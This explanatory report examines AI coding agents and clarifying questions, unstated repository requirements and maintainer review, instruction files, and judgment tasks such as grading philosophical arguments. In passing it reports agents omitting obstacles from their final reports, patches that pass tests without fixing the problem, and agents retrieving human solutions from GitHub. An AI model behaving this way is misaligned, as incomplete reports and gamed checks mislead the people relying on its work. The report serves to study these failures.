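The quality of the questions mattered more than their number. The team trained another version of the small model without rewarding questions that the user could answer. This version asked 2.5 questions per issue and reached only 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. In one issue about stray spaces in a PDF, the successful version asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from the typesetting system's internal spacing, a question few people reporting such a fault could answer.

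In that experiment the questions came automatically. When the agent has to decide whether to ask, results depend on how often it does. In the tool-use benchmark that Pu and colleagues adapted, Claude Opus 4.5 had solved every original task at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% of the versions with details removed, and 78% when it could question the simulated user, recovering 58% of the loss. On software issues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, about the same as on the original issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its score did not improve.

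Huang and colleagues estimated how much asking questions helped agents in AM-Bench by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This estimate is generous because it assumes the agent received a full answer and ignores any rule it had already broken. Even so, questions recovered only 38% of the loss from missing goals and 7% of the loss from ambiguous constraints. Agents asked too seldom to recover more. They rarely realise that they lack a rule, because they can finish the task without it.

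The simulated users all had the complete task description and replied immediately. Real requesters take longer to reply, may not know the answer, and may change their minds, so these recoveries are probably near the upper end of what asking the same questions would achieve at work.

### When asking pays

Questions also cost time. A person has to stop what they are doing, and the agent may sit idle until they reply. Pu and colleagues put the principle in general terms: an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of the interruption. For a single question, this becomes a simple rule. Ask if

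cost of the question < chance of a wrong guess × cost of redoing the work

Suppose a question takes three minutes of someone's time, the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, and a wrong guess means 30 minutes of rework. Guessing leads to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of rework on average, so asking saves 3 minutes. The break-even point is a 10% chance of error, below which the agent should guess.

The rule assumes that the question gets a useful answer. By the measure in *Asking What Matters*, only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were about information that the full issue contained. If the three-minute question has a 37% chance of getting a useful answer, it prevents 0.37 × 6 = 2.2 minutes of rework on average, so it is no longer worth asking.

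The harm a wrong guess would do can matter far more than how likely the guess is to be wrong. If a wrong guess means two working days (960 minutes) spent restoring a database, asking a three-minute question saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above about 0.3%. The agents in Ji and colleagues' experiment did not become much more cautious on live systems, though by this standard they should have.

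Models adjust how many questions they ask when told how available the user is. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was very busy or that the user was waiting to answer. Over 300 runs, the model asked the busy user 124 questions and the waiting user 266. Its average score, counting partial progress, rose by 16.7 points with the busy user and 25.6 with the waiting one. The 142 additional questions therefore added about 0.06 points each, less than half the 0.13 points per question with the busy user. Whether they were worth asking depends on how much the user values a point of progress, which the experiment did not measure.

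The chance of a wrong guess is the hardest number to estimate. An agent that has not noticed a gap in its instructions will in effect set that chance at zero, so the rule can't help it.

### Reporting what was missing

Guessing wastes less time on average if the agent states its assumption. In the three-minute example, suppose the final report states the assumption and the user spots the error immediately, so that redoing the work takes 10 minutes instead of 30. Guessing then wastes 2 minutes on average, so guessing and stating the assumption is better than asking. If the report leaves the assumption out, the user may find the error only after other work depends on it. If the rework then takes five hours, the same guess wastes an hour on average.

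Newer models have not consistently improved here. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it reported that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who isn't told about an obstacle could mistake partial work for finished work. OpenAI said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

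The harness can enforce some of this regardless of how the model tends to behave. Ji and colleagues propose that it reject an empty final message or a vague account of a dry run, and that it require confirmation before any broad or irreversible action. They have not tested either measure. The first would catch an agent that stops silently, and the second would let a person block a harmful guess. Neither would catch a wrong assumption behind a small, reversible change if the agent reported the job as finished.

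## Requirements that nobody writes down

Even a clear request leaves a lot out. A developer who asks a colleague to add a function also expects tests, documentation in the project's usual format, and code that resembles the code around it. These are implicit requirements, standards that the work must meet although the instructions do not state them. A newcomer can infer many of them from the existing code, but will have more trouble learning tacit context, such as why the team dropped a design two years ago or what kind of change a particular reviewer always rejects.

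Developers usually submit work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the project's repository (its store of code and history). A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the changes and either merges them, which makes them part of the project, or asks for something better. Maintainers commonly expect the following, whether or not the request mentions it:

- The change comes with tests, and those tests would fail without it.
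- The documentation covers the new behaviour.
- The code follows the project's style. An agent working on the code editor VS Code might write `(event) => {...}`, which works perfectly but breaks a rule against needless parentheses, as *ContextCov* (2026) points out.
- The code reuses what the project already has and respects earlier design decisions, such as which parts of the program may read the database directly.
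- The change fixes every instance of a problem. If a request reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both, in an example from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).
- The change leaves unrelated files alone.

### A correct function that fails review

METR (2025) describes a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source JavaScript library, to add a function that extracts part of a text, counting in grapheme clusters, the characters a reader sees. A family emoji is one grapheme cluster, but the computer stores it as several joined symbols, and JavaScript's built-in function can split it. The request gave the function's name and its three inputs, and linked to a related module. The human author's version came with 26 tests, covering Hindi and Chinese text, emoji with different skin tones, and positions beyond the end of the text.

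An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests, and the reviewer at METR judged its code functionally identical to the human's. The reviewer still considered it unfit to merge because it had too few tests of its own, inadequate documentation, formatting errors and poor code quality. The library already had a function that counts grapheme clusters, but the agent wrote its own code for this, including a new helper. It also added redundant type checks on each input. One branch handles text with zero clusters, but it can never run because the code calculates the count as the number of breaks plus one, which is always at least one.

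None of this changes the output, so tests of the output can't detect it. But the maintainers would have to read and look after the code for years, in a library that already has 8 million lines. The reviewer estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to make the code acceptable.

### Fifteen attempts, none ready to merge

The example comes from an experiment METR ran in August 2025 on 18 issues (recorded requests for a fix or a feature) from its randomized trial of experienced developers. Fifteen came from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold, worked on each issue in a prepared copy of the repository. The researchers then ran the human author's tests, which the agent had not seen. They threw out several runs in which the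 agent had found the human solution on GitHub, which hosts both projects.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of runs (±19 points), roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would predict. METR staff then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues and asked whether a maintainer could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

| Defect | Among 11 runs that failed the tests | Among 4 runs that passed |
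|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 that needed it | 3 |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 | 2 |

Every run had at least three of these defects, and three runs had all five. Excluding defects in the core function, runs that passed the tests had about as many defects as runs that failed. The agent had instructions to run any style checks the project provided, yet 11 of the 15 runs still had formatting or type errors. The prompt did not mention documentation, and 11 of the 13 runs that needed it had inadequate documentation.

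The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a run up to standard, and 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are a third of the time maintainers took to do an average issue from scratch, and they don't include reviewing the code and finding the defects. METR calls the estimates very rough because its staff made them by comparing each run with the human version and had not written the original code.

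Four passing runs is also a very small sample. Even if maintainers would accept half of all passing patches, they would reject all four one time in 16. Both projects are old and strict, so agents might meet the standards of a small internal tool more often. A better scaffold or a more detailed prompt might have helped.

However, the developers of these projects discuss everything in public, and the researchers judged that no issue required private knowledge. The agent therefore failed on requirements that it could have inferred from the repository. It would have less information at a company whose developers settle such questions in meetings and private messages.

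### Maintainers judge the patches themselves

In March 2026, METR (2026) ran a larger study with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, then the best-known coding benchmark, which consists of 500 past issues from 12 popular Python repositories. A program applies an agent's patch (its set of changes) to the code as it was before the human fix, then runs tests based on that fix.

Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues, written by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They worked on GitHub as they would in a real review, but were not told who had written each patch. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR counted patches that failed the automatic tests as rejected and mostly did not send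 them for review.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, mixed in with the rest. The projects had merged all of these patches years ago, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers have different tastes, and these reviewers saw old code without the automatic checks that normally run alongside a review. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% scores 50%.

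After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjustment is somewhat uncertain because the human rate comes from only 47 patches. A simple 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its error bars. But the gap does not depend on reviewers' strictness about final details. When the researchers counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

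The difference looks even larger in terms of time horizons. On these issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests decided success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Few issues in the benchmark take people long, so both figures involve some extrapolation.

### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave three main kinds of reason: poor code quality, which includes ignoring the repository's standards; damage to other code; and failure to fix the reported problem. Failures of the last kind had passed the tests, so the tests themselves had missed a functional fault. The mix changed from model to model:

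- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 had about the same acceptance rate as 3.7 Sonnet. Many more of its failures, though, were only a matter of code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

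The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would mean the gap is widening. METR reasonably treats this as weak evidence. The estimate had a standard error of 5.5 points, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers kept only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. The data cover five models and three repositories, which is enough to show a gap fairly clearly but not whether it is growing.

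Automatic tests can also reject good work. The study assumed that no maintainer would accept a patch that failed the tests, and in a small check this was wrong for only one issue out of 27. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) suggests that the problem is larger. It identified SWE-bench Verified tasks whose tests required details that the issue never mentioned, relaxed those requirements and regraded failed patches by leading agents. On these tasks, 64% to 72% of the regraded patches passed. On tasks that had raised no suspicion, 32% did, so the relaxed tests probably let some bad patches through. A hidden requirement for an exact error message is also an implicit requirement, but one that no maintainer would insist on. Some of the rejected patches may therefore have been mergeable, which would make the true gap between tests and maintainers smaller than 24 points.

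OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons for dropping the benchmark that February. Some of its tests were flawed, and models had seen some of the tasks in training. A model that remembers the merged fix should satisfy maintainers as well as pass the tests, so this leak probably doesn't explain the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which also scores with tests. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

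### A single attempt with no comments

The agents in the merge study had one attempt at each issue and got no comments on the result, whereas human contributors revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments. The human patches in the control group were the finished versions that the projects had accepted. METR raises this objection itself and doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review. It thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with quality and standards.

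The objection rules out using the study to compare agents with people. It matters less for comparing test results with maintainers' decisions, because both cover the same patches. If a benchmark counts a first attempt as a resolved issue, it is reasonable to ask whether a maintainer would too. But the study can't show how many rejected patches would have been accepted after one short comment.

Records of real pull requests include such revisions. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects on GitHub had merged 83% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, 65% by Cursor, 59% by Claude Code, 54% by Devin and 43% by GitHub's Copilot. Selection strongly affects these rates, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard bad results before anyone else sees them. The rankings are also unstable. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026),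 Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to be merged than Cursor's. Merge rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were also higher in the last quarter of the period than in the first.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarises work by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged most pull requests made with Claude Code, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that the revisions mainly fixed bugs, added documentation and brought the code into line with project standards. The projects merged pull requests that the same people had written themselves more often. The reasons reviewers gave for rejections mostly concerned the project's context.

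Agent pull requests also fail for reasons unrelated to hidden standards. Reviewers sometimes lose interest, or somebody else has already made the change. Another team studied 717 closed agent pull requests and could find no reason for the closure in a third of them. So feedback does get many agent patches merged, but it takes somebody's time, and the records don't show how many of the failures were about quality.

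### Benchmarks that grade what reviewers want

Several benchmarks from 2026 try to measure implicit requirements directly. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives every bug two sets of tests, one for the repair and one for an engineering requirement that a reviewer might impose. Each task also includes a patch that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement, to prove that this is possible. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) compared test results with compliance with projects' design constraints, such as rules for handling errors. The association between the two was never above 0.11 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Passing the tests is therefore almost no evidence that a patch respects the design, as METR's table of defects also suggested.

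The most ambitious of these efforts is FrontierCode, by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks created by more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are short, and agents also get the project's general guidelines on testing and style. Maintainers wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. Programs check most of the blockers. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, and another checks that the agent has not changed unrelated files. A language model grades qualities such as readability.

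In one task, an agent had to create a function named LOG_WARNING, which prints a warning to the program's error output, and use it wherever the project printed warnings. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error output. The result looks the same for now, but if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. The maintainers made this a blocker. Other maintainers might accept it, since such judgments vary. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

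When Cognition introduced the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest set that summer, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. In October Cognition released version 2.0, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and Grok 4.7, in third place, 28.6%.

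The share of patches that a maintainer would merge should be at least as high as these scores, because a patch that fails any blocker gets zero and any other patch is scored on the weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets. Nobody outside Cognition seems to have rerun the benchmark on these models. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists scores from an earlier version, but takes them from Cognition's own leaderboard. Still, these models are a year newer than any in METR's study, and even the best of them fall well short of what maintainers ask for.

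### Writing the requirements down

If agents fail on requirements that nobody states, the obvious remedy is to state them. Many developers now put them in instruction files, text documents in the repository with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness adds the file to the model's input in every session, so developers don't have to repeat the "guidelines, constraints, and conventions" it contains (*Do They Do as They Are Told?*, 2026). By early 2026, more than 60,000 public repositories had such a file.

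Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured whether instruction files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such files, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench. Four agents attempted the tasks with no file, with a file the agent had generated from the repository, and, where one existed, with the developers' file. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a small open-weight model.

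Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, used newer models but only 17 tasks from three repositories. Khatri also tested retrieval, in which the agent looks information up when it needs it. One condition gave the agent the whole AGENTS.md file at every step. Another put wiki pages about the repository in the agent's workspace, with a hint to consult them.

| Study | Context supplied | Change in tasks solved |
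|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | File generated by the agent, SWE-bench tasks | −0.5% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | File generated by the agent, new tasks | −2% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Developers' own file, new tasks | +2.4% |
| Khatri | Whole file, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% to 55.6% |
| Khatri | Whole file, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% to 56.9% |
| Khatri | Wiki on demand, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% to 55.6% |
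| Khatri | Wiki on demand, Codex with GPT-5.5 | 58.8% to 52.9% |

None of these changes is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. Khatri's experiment is too small to rule out a useful effect. It had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points, and Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

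Agents do follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Overviews of the repository, which the makers of agents recommend, did not help them find the relevant files sooner. A concrete warning did seem to help in one repository, whose file mentioned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% faster, though this result covers five tasks and Khatri presents it as exploratory. In an earlier experiment, Lulla and colleagues also found that agents with an AGENTS.md file finished faster and wrote less text.

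Both experiments scored the agents with tests. As METR's reviews showed, tests miss most of what an instruction file is meant to convey, so an agent could follow every convention in the file and score no higher. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite each request from their new repositories as a detailed specification. This made the tasks fair to grade, but it may have supplied some of the information the files would have added. The null result is good evidence that these files don't help agents write working code. It is still unclear whether they make the code easier to merge, but a trial with maintainers as judges could settle that.

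Khatri read the runs that nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the project. That fits most of the cases, such as a compiler optimisation with a bug in it, but one looks different. A task in a cloud-services library called for code that renews a login token before it expires, and the agent wrote code that retries after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a team could easily have a settled preference between the two and record it in a file. The actual file didn't help. Claude Code passed this task in two of three attempts without any context, one of three with the file and none with the wiki.

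Agents can also keep a memory, made up of notes they write for themselves and carry from one session to the next, but neither experiment tested this. The nearest equivalent is the generated instruction files, which didn't help, perhaps because an agent that summarises a repository only repeats what it could read there. Notes on what reviewers had rejected would contain information that the repository lacks. Gloaguen and colleagues leave learning from earlier tasks to future work, and advise developers in the meantime to write only what the repository doesn't make clear, such as unusual conventions.

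Agents may fail to meet a requirement even when it is stated. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents' average test pass rate fell 27 points when the task added structural constraints, such as required layers in the program. It also cites one in which an architecture document made a model's code conform better to the intended design, but cautions that such a document helps only if it is accurate. These documents go out of date as the code changes.

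*ContextCov* proposes turning the written rules into automatic checks. For the VS Code rule on parentheses, the software generates a search for the forbidden pattern, reports the offending line and suggests a correction, so the agent can fix it before anyone reviews the work. This suits rules about the form of the code. "Use the function we already have" is harder to check because a program would have to recognise when two differently written pieces of code do the same job. "We tried that in 2023 and it didn't scale" can't be checked until someone adds it to the file.

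## Tasks with no quick way to check the work

A judgment task is one with no clear, fast signal of whether the work is going well, such as choosing a research project or deciding whether an argument in a report holds up. By contrast, a program can report every violation of a rule about parentheses. Agents are at a disadvantage on judgment tasks because they can't tell partway through that they have gone wrong, and because AI companies find it hard to train them on this kind of work.

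### Feedback during the task

An agent converting data from one format to another can run its script, compare the output with the examples and try again. Retrying like this can greatly improve its chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right, an agent with a reliable test and time for ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Without a test, it has to submit its first attempt, which is right 30% of the time.

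A poor test helps less. If it passes every right answer but also a fifth of the wrong ones, then on each attempt the agent has a 30% chance of stopping with a right answer and a 14% chance of stopping with a wrong one. It ends up right about 68% of the time, and it can't tell from the test whether a particular answer is right.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes what agents can do when their work is easy to check. On the MirrorCode benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Each copy can be checked against the original program's behaviour, and agents completed tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. Agents were also strong at finding security flaws and at optimization. They were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or predicting what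 an adversary would do. Part of the evidence for this weakness came from eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

People can judge work without tests partly because they have seen how similar work turned out. A researcher who has watched twenty projects succeed or fail can often spot a bad one early. An agent would have to get similar experience from its training.

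### Feedback in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring attempts. GRPO, a common version, compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25. The two that passed are 0.75 above average, so the algorithm makes them more likely, and the other six are 0.25 below average, so it makes them less likely. If all eight fail, they are all average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

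Coding and mathematics suit this method because software tests or an exact match with a known answer can score the work immediately and at almost no cost. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the method's usefulness "depends fundamentally" on having a verifiable truth to compare with.

A choice of research direction can't be checked against an answer key. The result might take six months to appear, and in that time a single computer could run a one-minute set of tests more than 260,000 times. Even then, the result would be a poor measure of the choice, because a good choice can fail through bad luck or a budget cut. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because training depends on abundant data and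 reliable feedback.

Naam (2026) points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks also favour clear-cut tasks, even within computer science, because scoring is mechanical.

### Marking guides

If this argument is right, models should do better on checkable work than on equally hard work that is not checkable, and the gap should persist for as long as companies train mainly with automatic checks. But companies have an alternative to automatic checks. They can write a rubric, a marking guide with separate criteria, and have another AI model apply it. The reward is then a weighted average:

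reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

A grading guide's score is Σwc / Σw, where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A guide for research plans might give three points for a question that the experiment could answer, two for a proper control and one for a realistic budget. A plan with a good question and budget but no control would get 4/6, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the automatic check as a special case of this formula, with matching the known answer as the only criterion and a weight of 1. On that view, tasks differ in how reliable their grading guides are, with no sharp line between trainable and untrainable ones.

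Marking guides also help when every attempt fails. Eight bad research plans will usually be bad in different ways, so partial marks can separate them where a pass-or-fail check can't. Researchers call a reward that gives partial marks dense, and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposes building one with guidance from subject experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which a mixture of automatic checks and marking guides beat either alone. It also describes QuRL, a system that collects criteria for each open-ended question from the web.

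The weak point is the AI grader. If it misjudges a criterion 10% of the time at random, the average difference in marks between an answer that meets the criterion and one that doesn't falls from 1 to 0.8, which slows learning a little. At 40%, the difference falls to 0.2 and the model learns very slowly. Consistent errors are worse than random ones, because a grader that overrates confident prose will train a model to write confident prose. Some criteria also don't make grading any easier. Deciding whether a plan "asks a question worth answering" takes about as much judgment as grading the whole plan.

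### Transfer from checkable work

The other counter-argument is that skills transfer. A model that learns from mathematics to look for errors in its own reasoning might do the same in ethics or research strategy, even if it was never rewarded for work in those areas.

The evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics and code transfers to questions with no checkable answer. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well models judge arguments on such questions. They found that the ranking of models followed their general abilities, as transfer would predict. But letting models reason at length before answering typically did not improve the results, even though long reasoning is the main thing that training on mathematics and code teaches. Newer models may differ.

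Scores on their later index, which covers three tests of this kind, have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. So models have improved at this kind of judgment while companies were concentrating on checkable rewards. But companies also made many other changes in that time, including to model size and probably to the use of marking guides, so the trend can't show how much of the improvement came from transfer.

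*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, the 2026 analysis that had GPT-5.4 rate METR's older tasks, provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to check. A program scores nearly all of those older tasks, so the analysis could only compare checkable tasks that differed slightly in how easy they were to check.

### METR's judgment tasks

In November 2026, METR made a more direct comparison. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require a lot of judgment and are relevant to automating AI research, along with the longer tasks that have checkable answers.

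In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. These designs are hard to check because an evaluation can look sensible but be too easy or let models cheat, and the designers may learn this only after running it on several models. Coding benchmarks have had the same problems. METR's staff scored the designs themselves. They were demanding and suitable judges because they design evaluations for a living and would be the ones using the results.

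According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's story, METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. METR's own grades are milder for the newest models. It rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Both statements can be true if a borderline design is one that METR's staff would take seriously but not adopt. Faisal's account is similar, reporting that no design was good enough for METR to use but that the latest results were promising. "AI can't design useful evaluations" is therefore a fair summary of the models of 2025 but too harsh for Opus 5.5.

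In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The task probably used LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset by Cooper and colleagues that METR (2026) had used that September in a pre-release test of Opus 5.5. If so, the humans in the comparison were specialists who had written the marking guide and many of the arguments.

On tasks with checkable answers, by contrast, Faisal reports that recent models can finish work that takes a person about a week. METR's September test of Opus 5.5 also included a checkable task, a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which competitors train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent can time each change and keep those that make training faster, but it has no such measurement when it scores an argument.

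The training argument predicts this contrast, which comes from one organisation testing similar models at about the same time. But the two kinds of task differ in more than checkability, including in the human standard. For the checkable tasks, METR mostly estimated how long a person would need. On the judgment tasks, its researchers judged work in their own speciality, and the raters of arguments had probably defined what a good rating was. A model could therefore equal a skilled outsider at both kinds of task and still look worse on judgment. Designing an evaluation also requires new ideas, which a speedrun may not.

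Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in MIT Technology Review's story, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them. Matt Putz, one of the METR report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The grades are part of the reason, because growth in time horizons can be measured in doublings, but nobody knows how far it is from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it, or from there to an evaluation that METR would run.

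### Marking an argument with no right answer

The LMCA dataset is the best-documented attempt to measure judgment of this kind. Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if it has no accessible true answer and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by debating it. Whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory is a conceptual question, while whether a chemical causes cancer is not, because an experiment could settle it.

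The researchers grade arguments rather than conclusions. Philosophers have never agreed about utilitarianism, but people on both sides can agree that an objection involving infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to a proposal that covers only finite cases. Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, whether its claims are correct, how clear it is and how much of it is irrelevant. They also give an overall score.

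One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie ought, as a matter of morality, to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie does have a moral duty to marry her.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. Three raters gave this critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, which amounts to a moral claim because it endorses everything she believes about duty. That critique received 0.95, 1 and 1.

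Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. It reasoned that an "ought" inside the belief smuggled in moral content. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. When first shown worked examples, the model reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors. The case also illustrates a risk of using AI graders in training, since a model trained on Opus 4's scores would have learned to make the bad objection.

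To score a model, the researchers can compare its ranking of the critiques of each position with the human ranking. They add up the differences between the human marks for every pair the model puts in the wrong order, then divide by the number of all pairs. Suppose the human marks for three critiques are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the model's are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the first pair is in the wrong order, so the model's error is 0.4 / 3, or 0.13. Misordering two critiques of nearly equal quality adds almost nothing to the error.

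By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them. Cooper and colleagues combine it with two smaller tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index, weighting the dataset at 60% and each smaller test at 20%. Random guessing scores 0, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. The researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91, because the human marks are noisy and even an ideal judge would get only about 85 on the arguments (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). They loosely estimate that models will approach the ceiling on arguments around August 2027.

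One of the smaller tests has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory with an answer key, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Models score well below the ceiling on the dataset of arguments, which overlaps with decision theory but requires them to weigh an argument. Part of that difference may come from the multiple-choice format, which is easier in any case.

### When experts disagree

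Expert marks are a useful standard only if experts roughly agree. Four raters marked a critique arguing that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, still forces voters to think strategically.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
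| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Finnveden and Cooper differed by up to 0.39 on the critique's strength but by only 0.08 overall. Finnveden apparently saw it as a strong attack on a minor point, and Cooper as a weaker attack on a larger one. This is why the researchers score models by multiplying the mark for strength by the mark for the importance of the point attacked.

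Rater noise limits any measurement of this kind. If each rater's mark is the true quality plus an independent error, the correlation between two equally good raters is the square of each one's correlation with the true quality. Two raters who correlate at 0.64 with each other therefore each correlate at 0.8 with the true quality, and even a model that judged quality perfectly would correlate at only 0.8 with either rater's marks. Averaging the marks of four such raters raises the correlation with the true quality to about 0.94 but takes four times as much work.

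The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a small group of colleagues. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments in the dataset, so a model's score mostly measures how closely it agrees with her. Other researchers rated some of the same arguments, and the human raters agreed with each other more than they did with models. But people who work together and share a marking guide may also share blind spots, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the case and may add revised marks, but the originals stay on record.

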